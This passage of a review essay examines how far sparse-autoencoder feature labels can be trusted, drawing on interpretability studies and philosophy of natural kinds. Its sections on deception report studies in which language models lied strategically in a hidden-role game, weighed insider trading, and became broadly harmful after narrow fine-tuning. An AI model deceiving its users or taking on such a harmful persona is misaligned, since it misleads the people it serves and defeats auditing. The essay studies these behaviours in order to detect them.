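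In a later study, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) had more effect on a model's answers by choosing features more carefully. They first discarded features that seemed to track the format of the question, such as the order of the answers. They then altered the remaining features on the words of the question and the options, instead of only at the end. This changed the model's preference between answers more than altering random features did, and it corrected more wrong answers. Even so, they conclude that these features reflect competition between answers in a particular context. A label such as "error" would therefore overstate what the features do.

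### What discovery scores can establish

Patel and colleagues chose their features by comparing activations, as most researchers do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in October that this kind of evidence generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. Their proof covers correlations, differences between group averages and simple classifiers.

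Suppose a model's activations have two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 on every prompt that a researcher has examined. The model's score for some answer might be $2x_1$, $2x_1 + 50x_2$ or $2x_1 - 50x_2$, since all three formulas fit all of those prompts perfectly. But if steering adds 0.1 to $x_2$, the score changes by 0, 5 or −5, depending on the formula. The researcher can't tell from those prompts how large the effect will be, or even its direction.

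Steering often does push a model into states like this. In the groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues evaluated, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the variation the prompts produced. Each group had at most 11 prompts. A larger sample would cover more variation, but the researcher would still need to know that it covered the right directions.

The missing evidence is easy to get for an open model, because its gradient shows how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues multiply the change that an intervention makes, $\Delta$, by the gradient of the output score $F$, and average over prompts:

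$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

If an intervention moves the model's activation $H$ 4 units against a direction, and the score rises by 0.02 for each unit along that direction, the predicted change in the score is −0.08.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B continued "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by a discovery score hardly changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the general results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases where removing a feature had one. Predictions from a classifier's weights were right in 17% to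 35% of them.

That second range is worse than chance partly because the classifier used only the last token. If a feature is active only earlier in the prompt, such a classifier predicts no change. The gradient describes the effect of small changes and is less reliable for large ones. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, look for similar evidence in a feature's connections to later parts of the model, which they use to predict which features will steer its behaviour.

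Activating examples can still help find candidates, but these limits explain why features with plausible labels can fail when someone intervenes on them, as the neurons that Huang, Geiger and colleagues chose by label mostly did in GPT-2 XL.

### What the frog's eye detects

Even if a researcher knows both what activates a feature and what it causes, it is still unclear which of these the feature represents. Philosophers have debated the same question for decades, using a frog as an example.

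In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond to small dark objects moving through its field of view. The fibres responded when a fly-sized object moved across a photograph of grass and flowers, but not when the object and the photograph moved together. In a pond, a small dark moving object is usually a fly, which the frog snaps at and eats, but a frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it.

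The signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if the signal means "fly" or "food", but its eye has worked correctly if the signal means "small dark moving thing".

On the simplest theory, a signal means whatever causes it, so it can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's signal, so the signal would have to mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would be right either way. The same problem applies to feature labels. If a label may list everything that activates a feature, its stray rate is zero by definition. Counting "Buffy" as a stray activation of a feature for "buffer" requires some reason besides the feature's activity to leave "Buffy" out of the label.

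Fred Dretske's answer begins with what a signal reliably indicates. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that a state represents something if the state came to control behaviour through learning because it indicated that thing. Such a state is wrong when it is active and the thing is absent. This does little to settle the frog's case, because the frog's response is largely innate and, where flies and small dark moving things go together, the signal indicates both. Dretske accepted that what such simple systems represent may be indeterminate. He thought it becomes more definite when an animal can learn new signs of the same thing, because the thing is then all the signs have in common.

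Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the animal that uses the signal. In her view, a signal represents whatever condition must hold for that part to do its job in the way that made it useful in the past. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the target was nourishing, so the signal means "frog food", even though many of the things that trigger it are not food.

Karen Neander gives the detector a larger role in determining what the signal represents. Biologists explain how the frog's visual system works by its response to size, contrast and movement. She argues that the signal represents what the system has the function of responding to, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog's vision has not failed when the frog snaps at a pellet, even though the frog may go hungry.

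Applied to features, these answers favour different labels:

| Philosopher | What the frog's signal represents | Label favoured for a feature | Example for the "John" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What it came to control behaviour by indicating; unclear in the frog | Input-based, with evidence that the model uses the feature | Prompts that call for "John", if training gave the neuron its role because it marked them |
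| Millikan | Frog food | Output-based, stating when the effect is useful | "John" is the right next word |
| Neander | A small dark moving thing | Input-based, stating the property detected | Whatever pattern in the prompt triggers it |

Fodor doubted that natural selection could determine whether a frog's response is for flies or for small dark moving things. If every fly in the pond is a small dark moving thing, and nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly, frogs that catch one catch the other. The same problem arises with a model, which learns from text in which many properties occur together. Its training doesn't specify which of them a neuron is for. Experiments can separate the properties, as when a frog is shown a moving pellet instead of a fly, and identify which one triggers the response. But they can't establish whether a neuron's meaning depends on what triggers it or on how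 the model uses it.

SAE features add a further complication. Training shaped the model's neurons because their effects improved its predictions, which is at least something like selection. The SAE was trained later, and its training rewarded only reconstruction and sparsity. Liu and Deng reply, in effect, that features inherit a function from the activations they reconstruct. That seems right for the decoder's direction, if the model uses that direction. It is less convincing for quirks that sparsity creates, such as the "sta" feature's failure to activate on "state".

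Under all three theories, a signal represents something only if it has a role in the system. Williams and colleagues apply the same standard to research on the "beliefs" of language models. Early studies trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state carrying this information is not a belief unless the system uses it. Later researchers added interventions to their tests.

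### "Deception" features while a model lies

The word "deception" on a feature could mean several things, and an auditor needs to know which:

| What the label might mean | What should activate the feature | What suppressing it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The topic of deception | An article about fraud | The model writes less about fraud |
| Someone in the text is lying | A story about a dishonest witness | The model takes the witness at their word |
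| The model itself is misleading someone | The model's own false statement | The model stops misleading people |

An input-based label is usually based on other people's writing, so it gives direct evidence only for the top two rows, but auditors mostly care about the bottom row.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested that row with a game adapted from Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. Each model received the transcript of a game in progress and the role of the hidden leader. Other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game, and the rule against lying was not enforced. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

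The researchers then looked at labelled features in Gemma 2 while it lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most cases. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The four labels could still be accurate if they describe topics, because a player who lies by saying "I am a Snail" isn't writing about betrayal.

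Steering also failed to control the lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues used a tool from Goodfire to adjust more than 100 deception-related features in an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the model still claimed to be a snail when it led the slugs, even with a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at its lowest setting. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, which suggests that it worked for topics.

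These results are strong evidence against using such labels to detect strategic lying, but weaker evidence about the features' causal role. Some models played as few as two games, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. The lie may depend on many features at once, so suppressing one has little effect. Or the model may not need to represent deception to work out that "Snail" is the winning answer.

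It is also debatable whether the model was lying in the ordinary sense. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, and deception as intentionally causing a false belief. False statements in fiction and role play don't count as lies, so a feature for lying in this strict sense could reasonably stay inactive during a game. DeLeeuw and colleagues avoid the issue by defining deception through the model's output. That is sensible for an auditor, but the definition may not match anything the model represents.

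In a separate test, they compared SAE activity on 149 prompts that offered the model a chance to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of activity separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused. The most informative labelled features concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantities in structured data. Those labels seem to describe what trading looks like, so the result is better evidence that the features detect trades than that they detect deceit.

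### Steering "deception" and reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt used features with similar labels to study a different behaviour, how models answer when asked whether they are conscious. Before asking, they prompted the models to keep attending to their own processing. In Llama 3.3 70B, they also steered features labelled with deception and role play.

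The model claimed experience in 96% of trials when the researchers suppressed the deception features, but in only 16% when they amplified them. If those claims were an act, one might expect less deception to make them less frequent.

The conclusion that the model normally hides its experiences relies entirely on the label "deception". The steering result would look the same if the features promoted cautious denials or the standard statement that an AI has no feelings, or if they helped the model keep up the character of an impersonal assistant.

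The researchers did have evidence beyond the label. Suppressing the same features made the model's answers more accurate on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, so the features affect more than talk about consciousness. The researchers also checked other content that safety training discourages, such as violent and sexual material, and found no similar effect. This makes it less likely that suppression simply weakened the effects of the model's safety training.

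But a wrong answer on TruthfulQA need not be deceptive, because a model may be repeating a popular mistake. In the study by DeLeeuw and colleagues, features with similar labels in the same model failed to stop plain lies. The two studies suggest that "deception" poorly describes what at least some of these features cause. A more direct test would use questions where the model has been shown to know the truth and has a reason to conceal it. If suppressing the features produced honest answers to those questions without correcting simple mistakes, the label would be more credible. Even then, honest reports of what the model represents about itself would not establish that it has experiences.

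### OpenAI's persona features

The best-supported safety label of the three comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad examples from a narrow area, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, and it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The researchers started with the SAE features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, rather than searching for a worrying label, and then steered with the leading candidates. The most influential one was active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Raising it in the original model produced harmful answers, and lowering it in the misaligned models reduced them.

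The feature's activity also helped predict which of the fine-tuned models would misbehave. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples corrected its behaviour and made the feature less active. The input-based and output-based readings agree here, because villains' speech activates the feature and the feature makes the model talk like a villain. Followers of Neander and followers of Millikan could therefore accept almost the same label.

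"Persona" implies a little more than "toxic speech", namely that the model takes on a character whose traits come as a group. After training on bad code, the model also behaved badly on unrelated questions, which fits this idea. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared occasionally in the written reasoning of another OpenAI model after similar training, but this evidence is indirect because the labelled feature belongs to a different model. To test whether "persona" is the right word, a researcher could strengthen the feature on prompts where a villain would behave recognisably without saying anything toxic, such as by flattering someone to win their trust.

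## Whether features are natural kinds

Someone who calls a feature "deception" or "toxic persona" expects what they have learned from the cases tested so far to hold in new ones. This is reasonable only if the cases under the name belong together, as pieces of copper do. A chemist who finds that one piece of copper conducts electricity can expect the next piece to conduct it too. But white things, as John Stuart Mill pointed out, share little besides whiteness, so we can learn little about swans by studying snow.

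Philosophers call a grouping like copper a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* describes a realist view on which people can expect to reason better about things if they sort them into real classes rather than arbitrary sets.

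People build language models, so nothing in them is natural in the ordinary sense, but we can still ask whether a feature reflects the structure of the model or only the choices of whoever trained the SAE. If a feature reflects only those choices, its label may correctly predict when it is active but tells an auditor little about the model.

### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman argued in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, that past instances alone can't settle which general terms to apply to new cases. He invented the word "grue" to show this. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examined it before a certain time, say midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody examined it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits both "all emeralds are green", which predicts that the first emerald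 dug up tomorrow will be green, and "all emeralds are grue", which predicts that it will be blue.

A predicate is projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect more of them. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" does not, but it is hard to say why. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, discusses the trouble with dismissing "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions a time. Call a thing "bleen" if someone examined it before midnight and it is blue, or if nobody did and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before midnight, and otherwise bleen".

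Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions.

One feature in the Serbian study may track the Olympics only in scripts that are common in the model's training text. The labels "Olympic athletes" and "Olympic athletes, in a common script" fit every English example equally well and differ only on text in rare scripts. Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, but here the contrived label could easily be the true one. The same goes for the feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", except "state".

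Entrenchment helps little with such cases. People have long used "Olympic athletes" to make predictions about athletes, but almost never to make predictions about directions inside a network. A feature's exceptions come from its own history, including which texts were common in training and how the SAE kept the number of active features low.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a similar problem in image models. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, a direction that researchers derive from those pictures to stand for "basketball" may stand for "orange". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the point in terms of SAEs: when two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. Suppose that their directions are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and that both always have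 the same strength $z$. Then

$$z\,a_1 + z\,a_2 = z\,(a_1 + a_2)$$

and one merged feature does the work of two. Only data in which the two come apart can show the difference. A labeller has to think of the rival label before looking for such data, and there is no limit to the number of rivals.

### Similarity, common causes and purposes

W. V. Quine took up Goodman's riddle in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). He thought that "green" projects well because green emeralds resemble one another more than grue ones do. People are born with a sense of similarity, and natural selection has shaped it well enough for simple predictions to succeed. Science then corrects it, as when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes this as a move from an "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" to one determined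 by scientific hypotheses.

There is reason to be wary of labels written from activating examples, because an explainer groups the examples by what looks alike to people, or to a language model trained on people's writing. Natural selection never adjusted that sense of similarity to the inside of a network. But researchers can correct it in the way Quine describes. For example, password cracking and the fourth Gospel look unrelated, but researchers can group them once they notice that a neuron promotes "John" in both.

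Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some underlying mechanism keeps them together. For example, common descent and interbreeding explain why stripes, four legs and a carnivorous diet occur together in tigers. No single property is necessary, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. This account suits features better than a strict definition would, because few features are active on exactly the cases that any phrase describes.

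John Dupré denied that there is one correct set of kinds. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping of no use to a cook. Dupré held that both the botanist and the cook pick out real similarities, and that neither classification is more fundamental. He called this view promiscuous realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* illustrates promiscuous realism with psychiatric categories and the cluster view with biological species.

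Each account suggests a test for a labelled feature:

| Philosopher | What makes a general name trustworthy | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | A record of use in prediction | Find text on which two labels that fit the known examples disagree, and run the feature on it |
| Quine | Similarity that science has corrected | Regroup the examples by what the model does with them, and see whether predictions improve |
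| Boyd | A common cause behind the shared properties | Change the suspected cause, and see whether the feature's inputs and effects change together |
| Dupré | Real similarities that serve a purpose | State the purpose, and compare the feature with other groupings at that task |

Checking whether the "toxic persona" feature also produces flattery would be the kind of test that fits Boyd's account of natural kinds, because it would help determine whether a villain's traits share one source in the model.

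These tests take work, so researchers can first try the simpler check of training another SAE on the same activations. If a feature reflects the model, it should reappear.

### Does the same feature come back?

Before training begins, software fills an SAE's weights with random numbers, and a number called the seed determines which ones. The seed has nothing to do with the model under study. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and kept the same data in the same order. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, choosing the pairs that made the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

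$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,072 features each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training raised the overlap, while a larger dictionary or more active features per token lowered it.

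Features that recurred in more runs tended to have better-scoring labels, but a label's score does not reliably indicate whether its feature will recur. One feature had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a label about characters inside longer words. This pair, which Paulo and Belrose chose as an illustration, shows that a label can accurately describe a grouping that did not appear in a second run.

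The second SAE may have missed something real, since it too can hold only a limited number of features, so its failure to find the grouping doesn't prove the grouping is an accident. Paulo and Belrose cautiously treat an SAE as giving one useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They measured each feature's reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average rate was about 75%. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average is much higher than the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the dictionaries were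 smaller and the encoder directions didn't have to match.

The recurring features also contributed more to the SAE's reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The researchers removed random sets of features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions.

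A feature's label gives some indication of whether the feature is stable. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels could still get high detection scores, as Heap and colleagues had found in other models, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Testing whether features recur therefore reveals a failure that label scores do not.

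### When only the group recurs

The individual directions of the unstable features differed between runs, but together the features occupied much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not pure noise. In the same way, two surveyors can cover a field with grids turned at different angles, and each grid locates every point even though their lines don't match.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that real features can fail to reappear from one SAE run to the next. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The experiment doesn't prove that all unstable features in language models arise this way.

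Where it does happen, the region may be a better candidate for a natural kind than any single direction in it, because how the region is split into directions would depend on the random seed. A label on the whole group of directions could hold in every run, but Neuronpedia and similar sites mostly label features one at a time.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the full-data result early on, but the features still differed. In one design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Label scores were sometimes higher with less data, so neither good reconstruction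 nor good labels can show that the features have stopped changing.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that an SAE trained on a fixed share of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that every best solution contains the same features, so the theorem can't be used to argue that a model has a single best dictionary.

### Feature splitting

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and that choice affects which features it learns. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the number of kinds someone would report depends on the size of the SAE they read.

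*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the hope that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that don't break down further.

To test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features, researchers moved features from larger SAEs for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already had that information. Others improved it by adding information the smaller SAE lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 features had nothing similar.

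Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having fewer active features, so it favours "blue square" even though "blue" and "square" are more basic.

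Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right original label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

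This is good evidence that many features are not basic, but weaker evidence that they aren't natural kinds. Water is a standard example of a natural kind, even though it breaks down into hydrogen and oxygen. The second SAE also explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for the Einstein feature.

Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

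### A theory of atomic features

The strongest case for a single underlying set came in October 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model represents any text $x$ by adding up a few items from a fixed list:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Each $a_i$ is the direction of one basic feature, or atom, and $z_i(x)$ is its strength, which is zero for all but a few atoms. From this assumption, they proved that if the atoms occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many items on some texts.

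They explain the idea with the example of a person who has a tiny vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The person might coin the word "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree in a field, the person would need "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" together. Separate words for trees and sidewalks soon become the better use of a small vocabulary.

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a recovery principle: if researchers set the number of active features correctly, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries recover more of them. The guarantee covers every atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

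$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all the atoms after the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose there are six atoms, which occur in 80%, 60%, 30%, 20%, 7% and 3% of texts, and $C$ is 2. With three features, $T$ is 20 + 7 + 3, or 30%, so the guarantee covers atoms that occur in at least 60% of texts, which is two of them. With five features, $T$ is 3% and the guarantee covers five.

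The principle gives three predictions:

1. Many features of a small SAE have a match in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough SAE contains both a broad feature and the narrower ones under it, so a broad feature lost to splitting should return.

Peng and colleagues compared the feature directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learned from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. The SAEs ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually near zero.

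For the third prediction, they looked for features that matched known categories such as first letters, places and species. In one case they followed the best feature for "begins with a" through SAEs for Google's embedding model. The table gives the percentage of matching inputs on which it was active:

| Features in the SAE | Begins with "ab" | Begins with "ah" | Begins with "ap" | Begins with "as" |
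|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 100 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 98 |

The broad feature split and then came back. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, it no longer split. This kind of splitting may therefore come mostly from too tight a limit on active features, rather than from anything about the letter "a".

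### How far the theory reaches

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that features always become narrower as dictionaries grow. They don't contradict the seed experiments, because the two measure different things. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Those features could all be stable across seeds while most of the other 98% depend on the seed. Someone who picks a random feature from a large SAE is likely to get one from that 98%.

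The guarantee is also loose. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more. Embedding models also differ from the chatbots and base models that most labelled features come from, because developers train them to summarise a text rather than predict its next word. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream the natural next place to test the theory.

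One part of the mathematics bears directly on labels. Suppose a narrow feature, such as "dog", is active only when a broader one, such as "pet", is active too. With subscript $p$ for "pet" and $c$ for "dog", the same activation has many descriptions:

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

$\lambda$ can be any non-negative number. Both sides have a feature that is active on all pets and one that is active on dogs, so labels written from activating examples would be the same. But the directions differ. If $\lambda$ is 1, the "dog" feature points towards "dog" and away from "pet", and steering with it could have a quite different effect. So even if atoms exist, the theory supports labels for what activates a feature more than labels for what the feature does.

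The researchers also compared the two embedding models. Only about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in one (8%) had a counterpart in the other with closely matching activity, including features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetch plants. Still, agreement between models from different companies is better evidence of a natural grouping than agreement between two seeds.

### Features that share a history

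Boyd would want to know what holds a grouping together, not only that it recurs. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for an answer in how features develop. They trained separate SAEs on two small Pythia models at seven points in the models' training, and linked features from one point to the next if they were active on the same tokens.

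About 50 features in each model kept their pattern of activity through most of training, and most of these were already present after the first 1% of it. Removing all 49 from Pythia-410M raised its loss by 0.52, while removing a similar number of equally broad features that had not lasted raised it by 0.14. In Pythia-160M the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error.

A long shared history is the sort of cause Boyd had in mind. But the inputs that activated these features settled early, while the features' directions kept changing for most of training. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions back into the finished model, this did about as much damage as removing the features. The link between a feature's inputs and its effects formed gradually, so a label for one would have been a poor guide to the other for much of training. The features that mattered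 most in Pythia-160M marked boundaries between bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and had little to do with meaning.

### Concepts that people don't have

A network could have natural groupings that people have no name for. Freiesleben argues that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Developers routinely reuse parts of a trained image model for new tasks, which would fail if the model had learned only quirks of its first dataset. Yet a little noise, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Some of the patterns behind such mistakes are reliable in ordinary photographs. For example, a sweater's fine texture may identify it very well, even though people go by its shape.

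If so, some features will have no accurate short label, even if they are real, and people will be tempted to give them the nearest human word.

Freiesleben is more sceptical that networks store human concepts in single units. He argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The best-known evidence, from a 2017 study of image classifiers, meets neither condition well. Even its best examples overlapped by at most 30% with the region people had marked, and the study counted 4% as a match. As many as 37 units in one network matched "airplane". In later work, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

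His evidence concerns neurons and channels in vision models, and mostly predates SAEs. It doesn't count against directions that combine many neurons, and the recent work by Cammarata and Goodfire also presents neurons more favourably. The same two conditions apply to SAE features. The "deception" features that stayed inactive while Gemma 2 lied failed the first condition, at least for the model's own lies.

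Freiesleben also argues that if networks arrive at human categories just by learning to predict, people may have done the same, without the inborn ability to find natural kinds that Quine proposed. He adds that human concepts might instead be social conventions, and then there would be no particular reason to expect a network to share them.

### The dispute over one correct decomposition

Williams and colleagues question the assumption, made in much interpretability research, that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the correct level. A neuron's firing is a simple event to someone studying a circuit and a complicated process to someone studying ion channels. Different ways of dividing up a language model could likewise serve different aims, such as controlling its output or detecting deception. Williams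 and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps researchers predict, understand causes and intervene.

On this view, feature splitting need not be a failure. A dictionary with one base64 feature and another with three may both be right, just as "fruit" and "apple" are both good categories. Peng and colleagues could accept much of this, since their theory predicts that a large SAE will contain both broad and narrow features.

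The two sides differ more over variation that serves no purpose, such as the differences between dictionaries trained from different random seeds. A researcher may want a coarse dictionary for one task and a fine one for another, but no task calls for a particular seed. Pluralism therefore explains well why dictionaries of different sizes disagree, but it is a poor explanation of why two of the same size do, unless both happen to be equally useful descriptions of the same region, as the surveyors' grids are.

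The atomic theory would be hard to defend if SAEs for ordinary language models kept losing broad features as the SAEs grew, even with the number of active features set correctly. Strict pluralism would be hard to defend if independent methods kept finding the same features whatever their users wanted. The evidence so far is mixed, but it fairly consistently shows a core of common features that recur and a long tail of features that don't.

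### Labels for a purpose

*Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* discusses the worry that if kinds depend on purposes, any grouping could count as one. Magnus calls this the menace of triviality, and one of his test cases is constellations. Orion is a useful grouping for sailors, who can steer by it. But its stars lie at very different distances from Earth and only look close together, and an astronomer who measures the age of one learns little about the rest. Even though the purpose determines which inferences matter, their success still depends on facts about the stars.

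Which label to trust can depend on the task, even when all the labels are accurate. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for all kinds of dishonesty, and a large one has separate features for phishing emails, forged documents and white lies. A company that wants to filter phishing should use the phishing feature, while a researcher who wants to find every text about dishonesty should use the broad one. An auditor who wants to know whether the model misleads its users may have no use for either, because neither SAE separates the model's own statements from other people's.

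John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that AI researchers must solve some philosophical problems and evade others to succeed. Quine's general problem about natural kinds seemed to him to be one to evade. This is reasonable advice for someone who uses a feature for one narrow task and can check the results. For example, someone whose spam filter works on both last month's email and this month's doesn't need a theory of natural kinds.

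An auditor can't avoid the problem so easily, because the most concerning cases are ones nobody has seen. For auditing, a feature that recurs across seeds, sizes and data is a better candidate than one that appears in a single run, even if their labels score the same. Training a second SAE with a new seed gives a rough check on every feature at once. This check can't distinguish a feature for "deception" from one for "deception of the kinds common in the training text", since the narrower feature could also recur in every run.

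## How expectations shape what labellers see

Training a second SAE can show whether a feature recurs, but someone still has to read the feature's examples and choose words for them. Labellers usually expect a feature to have one meaning that a short phrase can express. Philosophers of science have long argued about how far such expectations change what people observe.

### Three ways theory can affect observation

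The philosopher N. R. Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking, because prior knowledge of a thing shapes how we observe it. Thomas Kuhn used the idea in his 1962 account of scientific revolutions. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) criticizes philosophers for rarely spelling the idea out. The idea covers at least three claims, which have different consequences for labelling.

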